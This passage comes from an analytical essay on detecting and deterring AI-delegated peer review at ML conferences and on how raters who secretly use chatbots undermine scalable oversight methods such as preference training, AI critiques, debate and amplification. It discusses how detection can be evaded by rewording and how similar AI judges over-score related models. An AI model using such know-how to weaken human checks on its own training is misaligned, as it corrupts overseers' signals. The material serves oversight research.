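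| Reviews that an AI wrote | Correct flags | Wrong flags if f = 0.1% | Share wrong | Wrong flags if f = 3% | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53 | 100% | 1,590 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 52 | 53 | 50% | 1,588 | 97% |
| 1% | 519 | 52 | 9% | 1,574 | 75% |
| 5% | 2,597 | 50 | 2% | 1,510 | 37% |
| 20% | 10,388 | 42 | 0.4% | 1,272 | 11% |

The same detector can therefore justify suspicion at one institution and be nearly useless at another. The estimates for large AI conferences fall towards the bottom of the table, where most flags are correct. But a rule that reduces delegation moves the conference up the table, where a larger share of flags are wrong.

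People often confuse a detector's false positive rate with the chance that a particular accusation is wrong. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026) takes Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. The advertised rate is the share of human texts that Pangram flags. If one review in 1,000 were AI-written, about 9% of Pangram's flags would be wrong even at that rate.

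Repeated flags on one reviewer are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a detector wrongly flags one review in 1,000 and its errors are unrelated, it would flag both of two reviews by the same honest person one time in a million. But someone whose natural style resembles an AI's will trigger the detector repeatedly, so the second flag may add very little evidence.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, then compare detectors at that rate. Their example of a strict limit, 0.5%, would still allow 265 wrong flags among 53,000 human-written reviews. Chicago Booth, the business school where both work, reports that they also advise auditing detectors regularly, because AI models and the tools for disguising their output keep changing.

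### Asking how the reviewer worked

Evidence of how a reviewer reached a judgement is a more direct indication of whether they delegated it than the finished text is, but gathering that evidence takes more of everyone's time.

A review form could log when text is entered, which would distinguish a review typed over three evenings from 700 words pasted one minute before the deadline. But many honest reviewers write in another program and paste the result, so the log is weak evidence on its own. A record of the reviewer's exchanges with an AI would be far more informative. An audit firm that supplies its own AI tool can keep such records, provided it tells its staff. A conference whose reviewers use private accounts would have only the records those reviewers chose to share.

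Drafts and notes can help clear an innocent reviewer. An annotated copy of the paper, or a draft of the review saved the week before the deadline, makes it more likely that a person did the work, although an AI can write convincing notes afterwards. A lack of notes shows little, because some people don't keep any. The institution should tell its judges at the start to keep their drafts.

The most useful check may be to ask the reviewer a question about the paper. In the example of the untuned baseline, an area chair could ask which settings the authors changed and why this made the comparison unfair. A reviewer who never opened the paper will struggle to answer without consulting it or the AI, but one who got the objection from an AI and then read page seven can answer easily. The check therefore tests whether reviewers can defend their judgement, not where the judgement came from. It works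 best in a live conversation soon after the review, since honest reviewers forget details too.

An author quoted in the Blog of the APA's *LLM usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025) was fairly confident that an AI had written one review of their paper. The reviewer did not respond to follow-ups, the editors did not bring in a replacement, and the journal rejected the paper although the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The author may have been wrong about the AI, but an editor has good reason to give less weight to an objection that the reviewer will not defend, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

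At ten minutes per review, questioning the reviewers behind all of ICML's 90,822 main-track reviews would take about 15,000 hours, or nearly nine hours for every area chair. Questioning only flagged reviewers would take much less time. In the row of the table where an AI wrote 1% of the reviews and f is 3%, the detector flags 2,093 reviews, which would take about 350 hours to check, and three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Nobody has measured how often reviewers would fail the questions, but if 60% of those who delegated and 5% of the others failed, about 311 delegated reviews and 79 honest ones would remain under suspicion. The share of wrong accusations would fall from 75% to 20%.

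Even then, 79 honest reviews would remain under suspicion, and more than 200 of the 530 AI-written reviews would have gone undetected. Chairs could also question a few randomly chosen unflagged reviewers. This would show how often honest people fail, and being questioned would no longer amount to an accusation. A conference also has to replace each review it throws out. After ICML removed the flagged reviews, some area chairs had to look for new reviewers in the middle of the process.

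## Setting rules that judges have reason to follow

Catching delegation after the fact does less good than discouraging it. A reviewer who thinks only of their own interests will delegate when:

S > q × L

S is the value of the effort they save, q is the chance that the institution catches them, and L is what they lose if caught. Most reviewers don't calculate like this. Of the 609 ICML 2026 reviewers who told Kim and colleagues why they had not used AI, 61.7% cited the rules, although the chance of being caught was often small. The condition shows how much a rule depends on reviewers' goodwill and what would reduce that dependence.

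### What ICML's reviewers risked

ICML's ban gives a rough value for q. The watermark caught 506 of roughly 11,000 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. In Kim and colleagues' survey, which left out those 506 reviewers, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using AI. If that share holds for everyone else under the ban, about 2,350 more reviewers broke the rule, and ICML caught 18% of those who did. The survey probably understates AI use. If half of the reviewers under the ban used AI, ICML caught about 9% of those who did.

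The chance of being flagged is much lower for a single review. Pangram's results suggest that AI had some part in about 25,000 of the 53,000 reviews under the ban, and the watermark flagged 795, or about 3% of that 25,000. A reviewer who used AI on five papers had about a 15% chance of being flagged at least once, if the risks were independent.

These averages don't show how much a reviewer's chance of being caught depended on how they used AI. ICML was likely to catch a reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the AI's answer, but had almost no chance of catching one who rewrote the AI's criticisms in their own words.

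As for L, Agarwal and colleagues rejected 497 papers, just under one for each reviewer caught. At ICML's acceptance rate of 26.6%, the average caught reviewer lost about a quarter of an accepted paper. With an 18% chance of being caught, the expected loss from breaking the rule was about one-twentieth of an accepted paper. If delegating saves three hours on each of five reviews, breaking the rule benefits the reviewer unless they value an accepted paper at more than about 320 hours of work. Many researchers would value it that highly, though they can reduce the loss by submitting a rejected paper elsewhere. Being caught can also damage a reviewer's reputation, since ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that the conference keeps a list of offenders and may share it with other venues.

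For careless users, then, the penalty was large enough to matter. A larger penalty would do little to deter reviewers who retype, because their q is close to zero. It would also make any false accusation more damaging.

### Why checking gets dearer as AI improves

Other institutions want their judges to use AI, provided that they check its answers. Suppose a check costs the judge c in effort and always finds an error if there is one, and the AI errs at rate e. If the institution pays a reward r for each error caught, a check earns e × r on average. It is worth the effort only if:

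r ≥ c / e

If a check takes $2 worth of the judge's time and the AI gets one answer in ten wrong, the reward must be at least $20. If the AI improves to one error in 100, the reward must be at least $200.

A larger reward doesn't necessarily cost the institution more, because it pays the reward less often. The average cost per answer is still e × c / e = c, or $2. The cost rises if the institution can't tell which errors the judge caught and pays for correct answers instead. With a 1% error rate, a judge who submits every AI answer unread is right 99% of the time. Checking raises the chance of payment by only one percentage point, so the institution has to pay $200 for every correct answer to make $2 of checking worthwhile.

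| AI error rate | Minimum reward | Average cost per answer, paying for caught errors | Average cost per answer, paying for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $2 | $20 |
| 1% | $200 | $2 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 | $2,000 |

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives their result as a special case of a more general model. A judge chooses how hard to work, and harder work raises the chance d of spotting an AI error. The submitted answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the judge misses it, so if the AI errs with probability e, the answer's accuracy is 1 − e(1 − d). If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/e as e falls.

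Yin and colleagues prove that pay must still grow without limit as the error rate e approaches zero, even if the institution uses random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy or rewards for agreeing with other judges. But pay may grow more slowly under these schemes. For a judge who is indifferent to risk, the minimum pay they prove necessary rises by a fixed amount each time e falls tenfold, instead of rising tenfold.

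The model assumes that judges care only about pay and effort, that nobody can observe their effort, and that they know the AI's error rate. Real judges may get that rate wrong, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes this possibility in its own model. A judge who overestimates the rate will check more than the pay justifies.

We have also assumed that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. Without that assumption, an institution could pay a flat fee and fine the judge c / e for each missed error, and a judge who checked perfectly would never be fined. But institutions discover only some of the errors that judges miss. If the AI errs 1% of the time and the institution discovers one missed error in ten, the fine has to be 1,000 times the cost of a check, and careful judges who made an honest mistake would owe it too. Conferences therefore have good reason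 to punish AI use, which a watermark can sometimes prove, rather than missed flaws.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that managers facing these costs may reasonably delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept its failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI whose failures are predictable. If all the errors of an AI with a 1% error rate fall in a recognisable tenth of cases, the error rate there is 10%, and a $20 reward again makes checking those cases worthwhile. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also suggests making inspection quicker. Halving the inspection cost, c, halves the reward needed.

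Yin and colleagues propose seeded items, which here are tasks where the institution deliberately shows the judge a wrong AI answer and pays a bonus for correcting it. If a share s of the tasks are seeded, the bonus has to be c / s, no matter how rarely the AI errs on its own. With 5% of tasks seeded, $40 is enough. The method works best when the institution controls the AI, but a conference doesn't control its reviewers' private chatbots. Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing data with assumed costs of effort, so how paid people would respond is still unknown.

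In an experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people and AI achieved better joint results when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgement was likely to add most. The bonuses also made the work more demanding, and participants completed fewer tasks.

### Why rewarding agreement backfires

An institution that doesn't know the right answers might reward judges for agreeing with each other, an approach researchers call peer prediction. The hope is that if everyone else reports honestly, a judge's best way to match them is to look carefully and report honestly too.

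Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show why this can fail. Their main example is students grading each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length, which takes no effort. Suppose that half the essays are good and that a careful reader judges an essay correctly 80% of the time. Two careful readers then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If both instead call every long essay good and every short one bad, they always agree. They earn more for less work, and their grades may be unrelated to the essays' quality.

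Some schemes try to prevent this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance. If half the essays are long, chance agreement is 50% for both groups, so the careful readers score 0.18 and those who look at length score 0.50. Gao and colleagues prove that if a scheme relies only on the judges' reports, without prior knowledge of how their observations are related, it cannot guarantee that honest effort rewards every judge at least as well as coordinating on an easily observed signal.

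When they wrote, judges who wanted to save effort could rely on a signal such as an essay's length or its grammatical mistakes. An AI now gives judges a much better signal, because its assessment is fluent, detailed and often right. Baumann and colleagues' AI reviewers also agreed with each other more closely than human reviewers do. A conference that rewarded agreement would therefore tend to give larger rewards to reviewers who delegated than to those who read the paper. The same danger exists wherever a manager grades inspectors by how often they agree with their colleagues.

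Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grade some of the items. A student's reward depends on matching the evaluator's grade on those items and is fixed on the rest. This needs fewer trusted grades than a scheme that also rewards agreement between students, and it gives each student a reason to be honest whatever the others do.

A good AI weakens this remedy too. Suppose the trusted evaluator is right 90% of the time. A careful student who is right 80% of the time matches the evaluator on 74% of essays, and a student who guesses matches on 50%, so careful reading gains 24 percentage points over guessing. A student who copies an AI that is right 75% of the time matches on 70%, so careful reading gains only 4 points over copying. The institution would need to check six times as many essays, or offer six times the reward, to make careful reading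 worthwhile.

Researchers are looking for schemes that need no trusted grades. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a way to score online workers when some of them copy from an LLM. An institution could also run the popular models itself and give judges no credit for agreement that the models' answers predict. But in peer review, this would penalise reviewers who make obvious but correct criticisms.

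### Banning AI and punishing breaches

Conferences and journals have adopted very different rules. Kim and colleagues reviewed policies from 2025 and 2026 and found that some venues ban AI completely, many allow it only for wording, and some also allow help with background or concepts. A few, including ICLR, rely mainly on disclosure and on holding reviewers responsible.

A ban on AI use is a clear rule, and some authors want one. At ICML 2026, authors barred reviewers from using AI on 29.4% of main-track papers. The conference did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy, so every reviewer it caught breaking the ban had accepted it. Under random assignment, the ban also reduced AI use, even though many reviewers ignored it.

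ICML deleted every flagged review. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had flags on more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of their reviews. If a flagged reviewer was the reciprocal reviewer for a paper, ICML rejected the paper. The 108 flagged reviewers who were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission lost no papers.

The obvious objection is that the rule also punishes the reviewer's co-authors for the breach. A doctoral student could lose their chance to publish at ICML because a co-author pasted in a review of somebody else's paper. Reviewing is confidential, so the student would have had no way to check that review.

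ICML's written rule allows it to reject every paper on which the offender is an author, but in this case it rejected only papers for which the offender was the designated reciprocal reviewer. Their authors had nominated that person to meet their own obligation to the conference, which makes shared responsibility easier to defend. A conference also has little else to withhold from unpaid reviewers. Still, a student on the paper may have had no real say in the nomination. Some ICML respondents suggested banning offenders from submitting for several years, which would spare co-authors whose papers are already under review.

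Another objection is that a ban makes people hide their AI use. *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reviewers will use AI anyway and carefully hide it. People hide AI use in other work too. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people by Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and more than half said they had hidden their AI use and presented its output as their own. These figures don't show that bans cause concealment, because the employers had different rules. A ban can also reduce AI use overall while making the remaining use harder to see.

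A ban may also lead some reviewers to quit. Agarwal and colleagues surveyed past reviewers before setting the 2026 rules, and about 40% said that losing AI help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. Only 150 and 74 people answered the two surveys, so the figure is rough, but it was one reason ICML did not apply the ban to everyone.

### Allowing limited use

ICML's permissive policy let reviewers use AI for understanding and polishing but not for judging. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) explains a narrower rule from the publisher Elsevier. Reviewers may use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they have written, or for a general literature search. They must use a private tool that doesn't keep, share or train on what they type, and they may not give it any part of the manuscript. They must also declare this use, except for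 basic checks of spelling and grammar.

Rules like these fit what most reviewers think is acceptable. They help people who write in a second language, and they leave the assessment to the reviewer.

Their weakness is that a reviewer can break them in private, perhaps without noticing. More than a third of ICML's respondents under the permissive policy reported a forbidden use, and some reviewers told Kim and colleagues that they hadn't known what was allowed. ICML's organisers acknowledged beforehand that they could not realistically enforce parts of the policy, such as the requirement to use AI tools that protect privacy. They also knew that allowing AI to polish reviews would stop them from using certain detectors to prove a breach.

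Elsevier's ban on uploading manuscripts is easier to understand and to test, because an instruction hidden in the manuscript can reveal an upload. But it protects confidentiality better than it protects judgement. A reviewer could describe the paper's method in general terms and ask an AI what usually goes wrong with it, without uploading any of the manuscript. The ban also prevents reviewers from pasting in an equation just to have it explained.

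### Requiring disclosure

ICLR did not ban AI-written reviews for its 2026 conference, but it required reviewers and area chairs to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for the result, including any falsehoods the AI introduced. It also prohibited using an AI in a way that breached a paper's confidentiality. The conference could reject papers submitted by anyone who broke these rules.

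When reviewers disclose AI use, an area chair can take it into account, but they have a reason to disclose only if doing so harms them less than the risk of hiding it. At ICLR 2026, that risk was small for reviewers whose AI made no glaring mistakes. ICLR used detectors only to select reviews for a closer look, and punished reviewers only when an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as false claims or invented references. This protected honest reviewers from false accusations, but did almost nothing about competent AI-written reviews.

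Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) recounts that Pangram began analyzing ICLR's reviews after the researcher Graham Neubig suspected that some reviews of his paper were AI-generated and asked for help on social media. Pangram's count includes both disclosed and hidden AI use, so it doesn't show whether the disclosure rule failed.

PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of papers that have not yet been through a journal, tightened its rules on AI use in October 2026. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) reports that staff had found apparently AI-written reviews with no declaration, and others by people who declared their AI use but published many reviews very quickly. Hiding AI use breaks the code of conduct. Under the new rules, PREreview labels a review that declares AI use an "AI-supported review" and doesn't add it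 to the reviewer's ORCID record, a public list of their work.

The label is useful to readers, but only reviewers who admit to using AI lose the credit, so those who want it have a reason not to disclose. PREreview avoids a similar problem by not asking people to declare help with polishing a few sentences, because readers might hold the declaration against those whose first language isn't English.

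ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* has since required anyone who uses an LLM on a review to submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the AI, as well as a declaration. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and programme chairs may. If the final review differs substantially from the original assessment, or if an AI wrote the original, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and may reject the reviewer's own papers.

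This gives the chairs something to compare with the final review, and a reviewer who delegated everything has to fake a first draft. An AI can write that draft in seconds, so this will not stop a determined cheat. It may stop someone who would leave a box unticked but would not fabricate evidence. It also makes honest AI use more work, and ICLR openly suggests that reviewers skip the AI and submit their own words.

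### Providing the AI openly

Conferences can also offer AI help themselves, which gives reviewers less reason to use it in secret. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality* (2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI commented on the reviews instead of the papers. When a reviewer in the feedback group submitted a review, the AI checked it for common problems that make reviews uninformative. About an hour later, the reviewer received its suggestions and could revise the review or ignore them. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs saw the feedback, and the AI did not edit the reviews. It commented on more than 20,000 reviews.

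Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative. That doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, and the result doesn't show whether reviewers stopped using AI in private. But the design has a clear advantage over a chatbot, because the AI comments only after the reviewer has reached a judgement.

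A conference can instead commission its own AI review and label it, as AAAI-26 did. This makes copying from an AI less useful to the reviewer and easier to notice, since an area chair can compare each human review with the official AI one. The timing matters because reviewers who see the AI review before writing their own may borrow from it.

ICML's community is divided on labelled AI reviews. Of 1,457 respondents, 53.9% supported a trial, including 31.7% who wanted the reviews only for authors who asked. Another 29.9% opposed them. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology, cautiously showed AI reviews only to authors, after they had replied to the human reviewers.

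NeurIPS 2026 is running a more direct test, in which it randomly assigned volunteers to review without AI, with an open-ended AI tool or with a structured one. Some ICML respondents wanted conferences to provide an approved AI that logs its use. The log would show how reviewers work with the tool, but reviewers who wanted to hide their AI use could still open a private chatbot.

### What reviewers think a conference can enforce

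Kim and colleagues asked people which policy they would prefer if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who answered in their own words, 43.6% said their preference would stay the same and 4.0% said it would change. The rest described a policy without saying whether their view had changed. Respondents most often said any rule on AI use would be extremely hard to enforce. Several praised the watermark but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

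The few who would change their minds disagreed about whether the rules should be stricter or looser. Some thought any permitted use would gradually expand, so only a complete ban made sense. Others thought unenforceable limits mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". They would allow AI widely and check the quality of reviews.

Many respondents wanted conferences to hold reviewers accountable for what they sign, whatever tools they used. One advantage is that a chair can check a review's claims against the paper without knowing whether the reviewer or an AI wrote them. But this would do nothing about errors the reviews share, because checking each review separately can't reveal a flaw in the paper that they all missed.

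### Overwork and dishonesty

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline AI use to Kim and colleagues often blamed their workload or unclear limits. Someone who meant to read every paper but ran out of time needs fewer papers, and someone who misunderstood the rule needs examples of what it allows. Penalties are best suited to people who never intended to do the work.

In the delegation condition, overwork raises S. An hour saved is worth more to a reviewer with six reviews due on Friday than to one with two, so the same penalty deters the busier reviewer less. Reducing reviewers' workload can therefore reduce delegation even if the chance of being caught stays the same.

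Reviewers may also use overwork as an excuse, so the survey can't show how much delegation it causes. ICML's records are consistent with overwork as a cause, since about 90% of the reviewers it caught had flags on no more than half of their reviews, and a reviewer short of time might delegate only the last few. But a dishonest reviewer who delegated only the dullest papers would produce the same pattern. The watermark also missed many AI-assisted reviews, so some of these reviewers may have delegated more than the flagged ones. A conference could test the effect of workload by randomly giving some reviewers fewer papers and comparing how often a detector flags each group.

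Reviewers' workloads are hard to reduce. ICML's main track needed 90,822 reviews from 17,310 people, or just over five each. To reduce that to four, ICML could recruit about 5,400 more reviewers, but many of them would probably be less experienced. It could instead cut the number of reviews per paper from 3.8 to 2.9, but that would make decisions less reliable. Kim and colleagues also suggest limiting how many papers each author may submit, which would bring the load down to four if it reduced submissions by about a quarter.

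## Finding where scalable oversight depends on a human's own judgement

AI companies also have human overseers, called raters, whom they pay to judge what a model writes. The companies use these judgements to train or test the model. A rater can delegate to a chatbot as easily as a peer reviewer can, but the rater's chatbot may be the model being judged or a closely related one.

Raters also need more help as models improve. Most people can tell whether a short email is polite, but few can judge the soundness of a 40-page analysis. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided, and many of them deliberately provide AI help. The developer then knows which model supplies the help and can measure how well people judge with it. When raters secretly use another AI tool, the developer is no longer measuring the accuracy of the people or of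 the official method, and can't tell which model did the judging.

### Choosing the better of two answers

The most familiar scheme trains a model on people's preferences. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then trains the first model, on new requests, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues for the scheme's role in systems such as ChatGPT.

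A rater's job is to report what a person prefers, and the reward model applies that preference to far more answers than people could read. If raters hand their choices to a chatbot, the reward model learns to predict the chatbot's choices instead, and the data would look normal. Zhang and colleagues point out that AI-text detectors are of little use when a rater only selects an option, because there is no prose to examine.

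Leading companies still use people for this kind of work. Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. They rate and criticise ChatGPT's responses, checking among other things whether a response is too flattering. If a contractor delegates that check to ChatGPT, ChatGPT is used to rate its own response.

Some projects allow raters to use AI openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of preference data whose annotators could consult a search engine and named models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Users of the data therefore know that these models helped produce the labels, and would not, for example, treat Claude's agreement with the labels as independent evidence that Claude judges well.

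### Giving the rater an AI's critique

A rater who can't find the flaws in a long answer may still recognise one when an AI points it out. In the earlier example of the untuned baseline, an AI could write that the researchers left the standard method at its default settings, and the rater could check page seven. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea called recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate more capable ones.

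The rater has to decide whether the critique is right and whether it matters. People who start from an AI's answer catch only some of its mistakes, so a developer needs to measure how accurately raters judge with and without critiques. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time alone and 88% of the time with critiques. If half of the judgements in the "unaided" group secretly come from an AI that is right 95% of the time, that group scores 87.5%. The critiques then appear to add half a percentage point instead of eight, and the developer may abandon a useful method. Hidden AI use among the raters who receive critiques could instead lead the developer to keep a method that doesn't help.

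*PrivacyAlign* (2026) describes a way to see how AI help changes raters' judgements. Raters compare two actions proposed by an AI agent. They mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits something relevant, then choose the better one and explain their choice in writing. They see an AI's comparison of the two actions only after completing these steps, and may then revise their answers. This works only if raters didn't ask another chatbot beforehand, and the same is true for peer reviewers who record a verdict before getting AI help.

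### Letting two AIs argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. The hope is that a judge can follow an opponent's explanation of a false step more easily than find the false step alone. If one AI argued that the new training method is twice as fast, the other could reply that the comparison was unfair and cite page seven, so the judge would have to read only that page.

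In theory, ideally skilled debaters could help a judge with limited time settle questions far too large to check directly. The 2018 paper tested this only in a basic experiment on images of handwritten digits, and left open whether debate works with human judges. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that, in later experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters could see information that the judge could not, but the benefit had not carried over to settings where debaters had little or no such advantage. Debaters may also win with an argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find, and Buhl and colleagues base their proposal on a newer form of debate intended to prevent this.

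A human judge who asks a chatbot which side won has let an AI decide the debate. Training then rewards the debaters for persuading that chatbot. If the chatbot is a copy of the model that plays both debaters, the same model makes the argument, answers it and picks the winner. An error in the model could then pass through all three steps unchallenged.

### Breaking a task into parts

People can also split a task into pieces small enough to check. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person divides a hard question into easier ones, an AI answers those, and the person combines the answers. The developer trains the AI to reproduce the combined answer, and the improved AI then helps with harder questions.

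Small errors add up in this scheme. Suppose a task has ten parts, the AI gets each part wrong 5% of the time, and a person checking its work catches 80% of the errors. An error survives in 1% of parts, so all ten are right 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If people hand half their checks back to the same AI and it repeats its errors, they catch only 40% of the errors. An error then survives in 3% of parts, and all ten are right only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

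Letting an AI decide how to divide the task can do more damage. If it breaks "Is this comparison fair?" into smaller questions and none of them covers the settings of the standard method, careful people can check every answer and still approve a paper with an unfair comparison.

Debate often uses the same technique. The debaters narrow their dispute to one sub-claim at a time, and the judge settles only the last one. This saves the judge time, but the outcome then depends on one small judgement. Buhl and colleagues also warn that a term could change meaning between sub-claims. "The standard method" might mean a tuned version in one sub-claim and an untuned one in another, and a judge who saw only the last sub-claim would not notice.

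### Three raters and an AI that is wrong

Suppose that three raters vote on whether an answer is correct, and that the AI they might consult is wrong about this item. Each rater is right 80% of the time unaided. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Now suppose that each rater hands the item to that AI with probability one half. A rater who delegates is always wrong, and a rater who doesn't is wrong 20% of the time. Each rater's chance of error is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, and the majority's is:

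3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

Delegation has raised the majority's error rate on this item from about 10% to about 65%. The 10% figure for unaided judges may be too low, since questions that mislead an AI can mislead people too.

Adding raters makes the problem worse once each rater's chance of delegating exceeds 37.5%, because each is then more likely to be wrong than right about such an item, and majority voting magnifies the error. The majority of 101 unaided raters would almost never be wrong, but if each rater delegated half the time, the majority would be wrong 98% of the time.

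A developer who looks only at averages would miss this. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of all items.

| | No rater delegates | Each delegates half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong, items the AI gets right | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Majority wrong, items the AI gets wrong | 10.4% | 64.8% |
| Majority wrong, all items | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| Two raters agree, all items | 68.0% | 80.5% |

Delegation improves both measures in the last two rows. Raters agree more because those who delegate all give the AI's answer, and the majority makes fewer mistakes because the AI is usually right. But more than half of the remaining mistakes are on the one item in 20 that the AI gets wrong. If the developer is training that same AI, these are the items where the AI most needs correction, but the raters usually confirm its errors.

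Two raters would agree on only 52% of the items the AI gets wrong, so looking at disagreements would help somewhat. But honest raters also disagree about items the AI gets right, and because the AI is right far more often than it is wrong, only about one split vote in eight would concern an item it got wrong.

### How often paid raters use AI

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that recognised AI text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used an LLM. Summarising is easy to hand to an LLM, and the researchers did not know whether the estimate would hold for other tasks.

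Newer results vary greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants typed, copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, another recruitment site, had used AI help for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures include people who only had an AI tidy their wording, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

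In a separate group of 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI, none were suspected of using it. With a group that small, the true rate could still be around 6%, so the result is weak evidence that asking works. On Mechanical Turk, preventing participants from copying and pasting lowered data quality.

Some researchers who hire online workers have noticed signs that the workers use AI, though many may miss them. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 58 had used workers to evaluate the output of AI models, and 44 had seen signs of AI use in their data. The most experienced researchers reported such signs more often (60%), which suggests that others had overlooked them. These figures count researchers, so they don't show how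 many workers used AI. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

The contractors who rate models for AI companies are closer to the people that scalable oversight depends on. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, a project can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid them to use AI. One contractor said colleagues use it "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Another admitted using it and shared what they presented as their termination letter. Mercor, which employs some of these contractors, told Cox it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

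Other contractors review this work and look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion. They are told not to use detectors, because these are unreliable, and not to use AI for their own reviews. Cox's evidence comes from a handful of people and doesn't measure how often contractors use AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, so a label can lack honest human judgement even when no AI was involved.

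Working conditions probably encourage delegation to AI by giving workers a strong reason to save effort. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a Mercor contractor given the pseudonym Katya. Her first project stopped without warning two days after she started. When she was offered another, she had 45 minutes between signing the contract and an introductory call on a Sunday evening, and she then worked until she had to sleep.

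These figures show that many paid workers use AI when writing, and that at least some contractors use it when training models, despite a ban. They don't measure how often raters delegate a choice between two AI answers.

### When the judge resembles the model it judges

A rater who delegates may pick an AI that shares the rated model's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such a judge is too generous. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, and nine AI judges decided without an answer key whether each written answer was correct.

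Goel and colleagues also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, to measure how alike they were:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would give the same answer if they were otherwise unrelated. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions should agree on 82% of them. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

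Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because capable models resemble capable judges and also give better answers. But after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation for each judge was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test, 51% to 41%.

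If the judge and the model share a factual error, the judge will mark the wrong answer as correct, even if it has no preference for the model's style. The study can't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, and it covers models from 2024 on questions with definite answers. But it suggests that choosing a judge from another company may not be enough if the two models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and, like Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike.

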